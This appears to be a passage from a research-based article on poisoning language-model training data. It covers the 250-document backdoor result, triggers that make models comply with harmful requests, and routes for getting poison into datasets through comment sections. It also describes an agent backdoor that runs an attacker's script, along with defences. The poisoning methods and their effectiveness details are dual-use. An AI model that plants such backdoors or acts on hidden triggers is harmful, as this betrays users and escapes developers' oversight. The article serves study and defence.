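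They also fed fully poisoned batches to three checkpoints, taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 batches. With the learning rate (the size of each update) held equal, the attack had a high success rate on all three after four batches, although the last checkpoint had seen four times as much clean text as the first. Four batches of 1,024 examples contain about 4,100 poisoned examples, many more than 250. Some of the difference must come from packing the poisoned examples so densely, but the number needed evidently depends on the behaviour and the way the poison arrives.

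The backdoor did little harm to the model's normal behaviour. Pythia did not switch language without the trigger, and its scores on standard tests hardly changed. At first it sometimes responded to phrases that resembled the trigger, but further training on clean data soon corrected this. That would help an attacker, because a backdoor that responds only to the exact trigger is harder to find by accident.

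### Poison in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning data often comes from contractors or other outside suppliers. Fine-tuning let the group test a more dangerous backdoor. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refuses harmful requests, to comply with them when the trigger was present. They mixed the poisoned examples into datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples and ran each setting five times. The success rate depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and making the dataset a hundred times larger had very little effect.

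The group also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, though OpenAI does not disclose how the training works. The model showed the same pattern, both for harmful requests and for the switch to German. It needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests, and the group could not determine why.

One Llama model, fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with none that lacked it. It also lost some general ability, correctly answering 75 per cent of the school science questions in ARC Easy, compared with 95 per cent for the original model. A model fine-tuned without any poison scored only 50 per cent, so the rest of the fine-tuning data probably caused the decline. Each of these scores comes from only 100 questions.

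The order of the data mattered more than its amount. Poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through fine-tuning. If they all came at the start, the clean examples that followed could erase most of the effect. If they all came at the end and the learning rate stayed constant, 100 or more worked well but 20 failed, even though 20 were enough to plant the backdoor at the start. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. When they lowered the learning rate towards zero during fine-tuning, as developers often do, poison at the end became ineffective because the last updates were too small to teach the model much.

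The learning rate also had a large effect in GPT-3.5-turbo. In datasets of 1,000 examples, an attack to make the model switch to German needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest to succeed 80 per cent of the time.

### What "near-constant" means

The title says "near-constant" because the required number does seem to rise with the dataset, though extremely slowly. The group used a program that searches for simple equations to fit their results. For GPT-3.5-turbo and the switch to German, it found

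$$\text{success} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{b}}$$

where *n* is the number of examples in the dataset and *b* is the number of them that are poisoned. With no poison, the exponent is 1 and success is 2/*n*, which is close to zero. Each poisoned example reduces the exponent by a tenth. As the exponent approaches zero, success approaches 1, however large *n* is.

Solving for *b* gives the number of poisoned examples needed to reach a success rate *S*:

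$$b = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{\ln(n/2)}{\ln(1/S)}\right)}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

The formula depends on the size of the dataset only through the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows very slowly. For 80 per cent success, it gives about 32 poisoned examples when *n* is 1,000, 35 when it is 10,000 and 37 when it is 100,000. Over that range, the poison rate falls from 3.2 per cent to 0.037 per cent. Increasing the dataset a hundredfold adds five poisoned examples, whereas the change in learning rate added 70.

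The formula poorly predicts how many poisoned examples are needed. In the experiments, GPT-3.5-turbo needed between 50 and 90 to pass 80 per cent success, while the formula predicts about 95 per cent or more with 50. That is hard to reconcile with the average error of less than one percentage point that Souly and colleagues report for the fit. The formula is useful for showing that the number needed depends only weakly on *n*, which agrees with the raw results.

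The search produced an equation of a similar shape for Llama, but the equation it produced for Pythia does not include the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data, or to the mathematical operations the program may use, can lead to different equations, and they call their results scaling trends instead of laws.

### How long the backdoors last

An attacker also needs the backdoor to survive any training that follows the poisoning. In the main experiment, the poisoned documents were spread throughout pretraining, so the models never ended with a long stretch of training on clean text, which might have weakened the backdoor.

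After poisoning Pythia, Souly and colleagues continued with clean pretraining for at least 1,700 more steps, and the attack success rate slowly declined. Models that had all reached nearly 100 per cent lost the backdoor at different speeds, depending on how the poison had been mixed into their batches. They drew no conclusion about which kind of mixture makes a backdoor last longest, because they had only three to compare. In the Llama experiments with all the poison at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples reduced the success rate to almost zero.

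Training aimed at the hidden behaviour worked faster. The group built a small "simulated alignment" dataset of German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for the safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Training on this dataset reduced the attack success rate in Pythia to nearly zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30 per cent. The test favoured the defender, because the examples taught the model not to answer in German, which was what the backdoor made it do. A developer who does not know what an attacker has planted cannot choose the training data so precisely.

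None of the experiments followed a backdoor from pretraining through realistic post-training to a finished assistant, and Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. In earlier work, Zhang and colleagues put their models through a simplified version of post-training. The gibberish backdoor survived, but the one meant to make models comply with harmful requests had no consistent effect on safety afterwards. Souly and colleagues established the figure of 250 documents for the gibberish backdoor, which is one of the easiest to plant and, on that earlier evidence, one of the more durable.

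## How the 250-document finding was received and tested afterwards

Hicks and Mavroudis presented the finding to the public as a warning. In *ChatGPT and other AI models can be ‘poisoned’ to spew gibberish*, The Independent quoted them calling the result "surprising and concerning" and saying that an attacker could fairly easily create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles. Witts (2025) quoted them in *It’s Much Easier To Poison AI Models Than Previously Thought* as saying that anyone can publish text intended to harm a model on a website or blog.

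Anthropic was less worried about helping attackers. When it announced the study, it argued that an attacker's main difficulty had always been getting text into the training data, and that someone who could guarantee one web page's inclusion could simply make that page longer. It also thought poisoning somewhat favoured the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the dataset and the finished model.

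Hicks and Mavroudis are right that 250 documents are easy to write. It is harder to leave them on Wikipedia than on a blog, though, because volunteers remove nonsense and the text has to still be there when someone copies the site for a dataset. Anthropic's longer page can't fully replace many documents either. In the 2025 experiments, models needed more poison when it arrived in a few dense batches, and developers' tools for cleaning web text often discard pages that have an unusual length or too much repetition.

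### Press and official accounts

The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Much of the press coverage left this out. TechRadar, in *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?*, wrote that simple attacks could shatter "even today's most advanced LLMs". PC Gamer repeated Anthropic's line that 250 documents could plant a backdoor whatever the size of the model or its training data.

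The researchers themselves had used the wording "regardless of model size". Davies and Gal used it when they announced the work of Souly and colleagues, and Hicks and Mavroudis made the same claim in their own statement.

InfoQ, in *Anthropic Finds LLMs Can Be Poisoned Using Small Number of Documents* (2025), reported that the attacks become easier as models grow. This is true in that an attacker needs to poison a smaller share of the training data, but the number of documents needed does not fall. OODA Loop, in *Researchers find just 250 malicious documents can leave LLMs vulnerable to backdoors*, repeated the researchers' caveat that a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is unlikely to pose much risk in the most advanced models.

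The unqualified version of the finding was still being repeated on 4 December 2026, when Anand (2026) wrote in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that an attacker needs no more than 250 documents to open a backdoor in a language model, without mentioning the model's size. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote more cautiously in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* that poisoning "may be easier than previously believed". The institute helped run the study, so its account is not independent confirmation.

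### Getting poisoned text into a training set

Between a web page and a training dataset there are several steps at which poisoned text can drop out. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the losses for text that an outsider posts in the comment sections of other people's websites. For a page picked at random from the web, the chance that a planted comment reaches the dataset is

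$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{comment extracted}) \times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

$$= 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

Graf and colleagues examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most open training datasets, and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with short questions and answers of their own. They then ran the pages through the software behind Dolma 3, an open dataset. The step that reduces a page to plain text kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages passed the filters for format, language and quality.

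An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the dataset has to try about 190,000 pages if each attempt has a 0.13 per cent chance of success. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider that feasible with automated posting. Most attempts fail because the page has no comments, and an attacker could skip those pages. The chance is about 4 per cent on pages with comments, so the attacker would need to try about 6,300 of them.

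In other ways the estimate is too generous to the attacker. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, to avoid harming anyone, so their figures do not fully account for moderators and spam filters. The planted comments also averaged only 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 texts of this length can plant a backdoor. Together they would contain about 12,500 tokens, 3 per cent of the 420,000 in the 2025 experiment.

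Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal from gibberish poison, the kind used to get the figure of 250, but that about two-thirds of planted false claims, which look like ordinary text, kept their meaning.

Online advertisements proved useless to attackers because their content does not appear in the plain text that crawlers collect. Anthropic was right that access is the main constraint on attackers, and how severe that constraint is depends on the route they use.

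### Whether the effect survives fine-tuning

Graf and colleagues also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing this sort of poison. The planted passages praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and contained no trigger. The researchers measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

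The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points. The amount of poison follows from the group's ratio of about 40 training tokens per parameter.

| Model size | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Increase after pretraining | Increase after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
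| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |

After pretraining on similar amounts of poison, the two models had shifted by similar amounts, even though the larger one was trained on about eleven times as much text overall. This fits the 2025 finding that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data. Other pairs fit less well. About 600,000 poisoned tokens shifted the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 shifted the largest model by only 11.2.

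Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed much of the effect, especially in the larger models. In these four cases, the small model kept 40 to 58 per cent of its shift and the larger one kept about 15 per cent. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, kept 14 per cent at the highest poison rate. On this evidence, an attacker who wants to promote a company through a finished assistant would gain little, though the models tested are tiny by current standards.

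### A backdoor that makes an agent run commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor from pretraining to a finished product, which Souly and colleagues had not done, and used a much more dangerous backdoor. They built agents that turn a user's request into terminal commands. The backdoor made the agent write a command that would download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change the script at any time, so would not have to decide in advance what harm to do.

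The group pretrained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poison. It then post-trained them only on clean data, starting with conversations and terminal tasks, followed by examples of safe answers and then tasks for reinforcement learning.

One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths already exist on that company's machines, so the attacker would not need to plant anything after training.

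For each of about 1,000 requests containing a trigger, Hu and colleagues let the agent answer 32 times. Their headline figure counts a request as a success if at least one of the 32 answers contained the harmful command. This can make a weak backdoor look strong. If the chance on each try is *p*, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{32}$$

which turns 2 per cent into 48 per cent. They also published the rate for single answers:

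| Model size | Company path, at least 1 of 32 | Company path, single answer | Rare string, at least 1 of 32 | Rare string, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The success rate of about 92 per cent in the paper's summary therefore falls to about 51 per cent for a single answer. That is still alarming for an agent that might meet such a path many times a day, and Hu and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that an attacker needs to succeed only once. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explained the counting in *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026) and warned readers not to take 92.7 per cent as the risk in one run.

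Both measures rose with model size, but results varied a lot between training runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the company path, the headline figure ranged from 24 to 84 per cent across three runs. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well as clean agents on ordinary tasks.

The attack's success depended heavily on how the group wrote the poison. One version imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. The other was ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change, that stated the rule as a fact. In the largest model, with the company path, the headline success rate was 3.2 per cent for the conversations and 92.7 per cent for the prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrites an imitated response but does not correct something the model has learned as fact.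 The prose is also harder to recognise, and therefore harder to filter out of the data.

The attack required far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues equate 0.0005 per cent of their data with 2,500 documents, so 0.1 per cent is roughly 500,000. They tested the 2,500-document amount only with the rare string, in a single training run of the largest model. The agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 1.4 per cent of requests, compared with 20.0 per cent in the matching run with 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned. It is unknown how well the more effective company path would work with only 2,500 documents.

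### Why the two studies disagree about size

Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after fine-tuning, while Hu and colleagues found that the attack was more successful on larger models. The two groups measured different effects. The poison in Graf's study changed how the model portrayed a company in general, and the poison in Hu's study trained the model to respond to a specific signal.

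Larger models may learn faster from all their data, including the clean data that comes later. Clean conversations teach a model how to answer ordinary questions, which can weaken a general bias. They contain no triggers, so they do little to weaken a response that depends on one. If so, a larger model would both forget the bias and learn the backdoor more quickly. Neither group tested this explanation, which would require training models in the same way on the same poison, with and without a trigger.

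Differences in design may also contribute. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same text and poison, whereas Graf and colleagues gave larger models more text. The two studies also used different styles of poison, and Hu and colleagues' largest model was smaller than Graf and colleagues' middle one.

Hu's result agrees with the earlier finding by Bowen and colleagues that larger models learn harmful behaviour faster. In one of their scenarios, an attacker hides harmful questions and answers in an otherwise harmless dataset to get past the checks on a commercial fine-tuning service. Bowen and colleagues poisoned the models during fine-tuning, so their results provide little evidence on whether larger models would keep the harmful behaviour through later training.

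### When clean data strengthens the poison

The 2025 study found that extra clean data did little to weaken a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found cases where it made a backdoor stronger.

In their main experiment, they told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the group added to the training data 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the fine-tuned copy gave German answers to 72 per cent of questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

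Longer training did not explain this, because the group got no German when it trained on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German in at most 4 per cent of answers.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. Suppose the model credits the German trait partly to the task, continuing a list, and partly to the trigger, the name Michael:

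$$\text{trait} = a \cdot \text{task} + b \cdot \text{trigger}$$

In the poisoned lists the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data determine only the sum *a* + *b*, and training tends to put most of the weight on the task. Mentioning Michael in a question about something else then has little effect. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, which pushes *a* towards zero, so training attributes the German to the trigger instead.

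The same thing happened with text that showed the trait more openly. Fine-tuning on 600 outdated bird names, again for Michael, had little effect until the group added modern bird names for other users. Qwen3-8B then wrote like someone from the nineteenth century in 72 per cent of its answers to Michael. In a test with examples of cheating on tasks, adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful answers when the trigger was present from 7 to 16 per cent.

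The clean data must closely resemble the poisoned data and lack the trigger. Unrelated material weakened the effect, and a minimum number of poisoned examples was still needed. All the language-model experiments involved fine-tuning small models, so they don't show that ordinary web text would strengthen a backdoor planted in pretraining. But a developer who buys fine-tuning data from several suppliers and checks each batch separately could miss a backdoor, because a batch that looks harmless in a trial run may plant one when combined with the rest.

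### Damage that depends on the poison rate

Counting documents makes sense for a backdoor, because clean text rarely contains the trigger and so rarely contradicts what the poison teaches. General damage to a model is different. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with matching clean ones on ordinary text. They found that the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, depended on the poison rate ε approximately as

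$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where *C* and the exponent *a* vary with the model's size and the stage of training.

A standard argument gives an exponent of *a* = 2. A small amount of poison moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to the poison rate ε, and near the best setting, the damage from a small move grows with the square of the distance. Cutting the poison rate to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. The measured exponent was not a whole number, so this argument, which assumes smoothness, cannot be complete.

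In a simplified model where rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information, Halder and colleagues found that damage scales as a fractional power of the poison rate. Limiting the influence of these examples keeps poison out but also loses information, and the best compromise changes with the poison rate. The exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2) when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, and 2 − 2/*q* when data are plentiful, where *q* describes how quickly extreme examples become rare. For *q* = 4, cutting the poison rate to a tenth reduces the damage by a factor of about 5 in the first case and 32 in the second.

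The group used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do, and it did not measure whether any backdoor worked. Its results are compatible with the 250-document finding, because an attacker has to corrupt a meaningful share of a model's data to make the model worse at everything, but not to plant a response to a rare phrase.

### Defences

Graf and colleagues propose that developers either remove comments before training or filter them separately from the main text of a page. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page over time to spot new comments. Website owners could require logins and limit how fast users can post.

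A filter for backdoors has to be extremely thorough if a few hundred missed documents are enough to plant one. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack through fine-tuning data that worked across model families and beat even unrealistically strong dataset-level defences. In November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda reported some progress against it in *GhostBusters*, with a method that identifies the hidden trait from the training data without anyone specifying the trait in advance. They developed the method on matched poisoned and clean datasets, a more controlled setting than text from the open web.

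These results weaken Anthropic's argument that the defender has the advantage of moving last. A defender who cannot recognise the poison gains nothing from inspecting the data later, and an attacker can test poison against any public filter in advance. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggests that companies restrict information about their filters for this reason, and that they track where training data came from. It also proposes exercises in which one team tries to get poison past another team's best defences.

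Hu and colleagues have more confidence in limiting what an agent can do. Whatever the trigger, their backdoor causes harm only if the agent's command runs. A developer can confine the agent to an isolated environment, give it few permissions and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures protect against harmful commands but would not stop a poisoned chatbot from recommending a particular vaccine or car.

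### Attacks outside the laboratory

The studies above are all controlled experiments. In July 2026, Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, reported another demonstration, in which a security researcher poisoned an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, in about an hour for less than $100. It concerns the risk of downloading a model that someone else has altered, rather than the risk of a developer collecting text that an attacker has planted on the web.

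Some people are trying to poison AI systems through the web. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) describes a Reddit community devoted to this, with 46,000 followers, and a campaign that once got DuckDuckGo's AI summary to report falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries usually draw on pages found at the time of the search, so the story could have appeared there without entering any model's training data.
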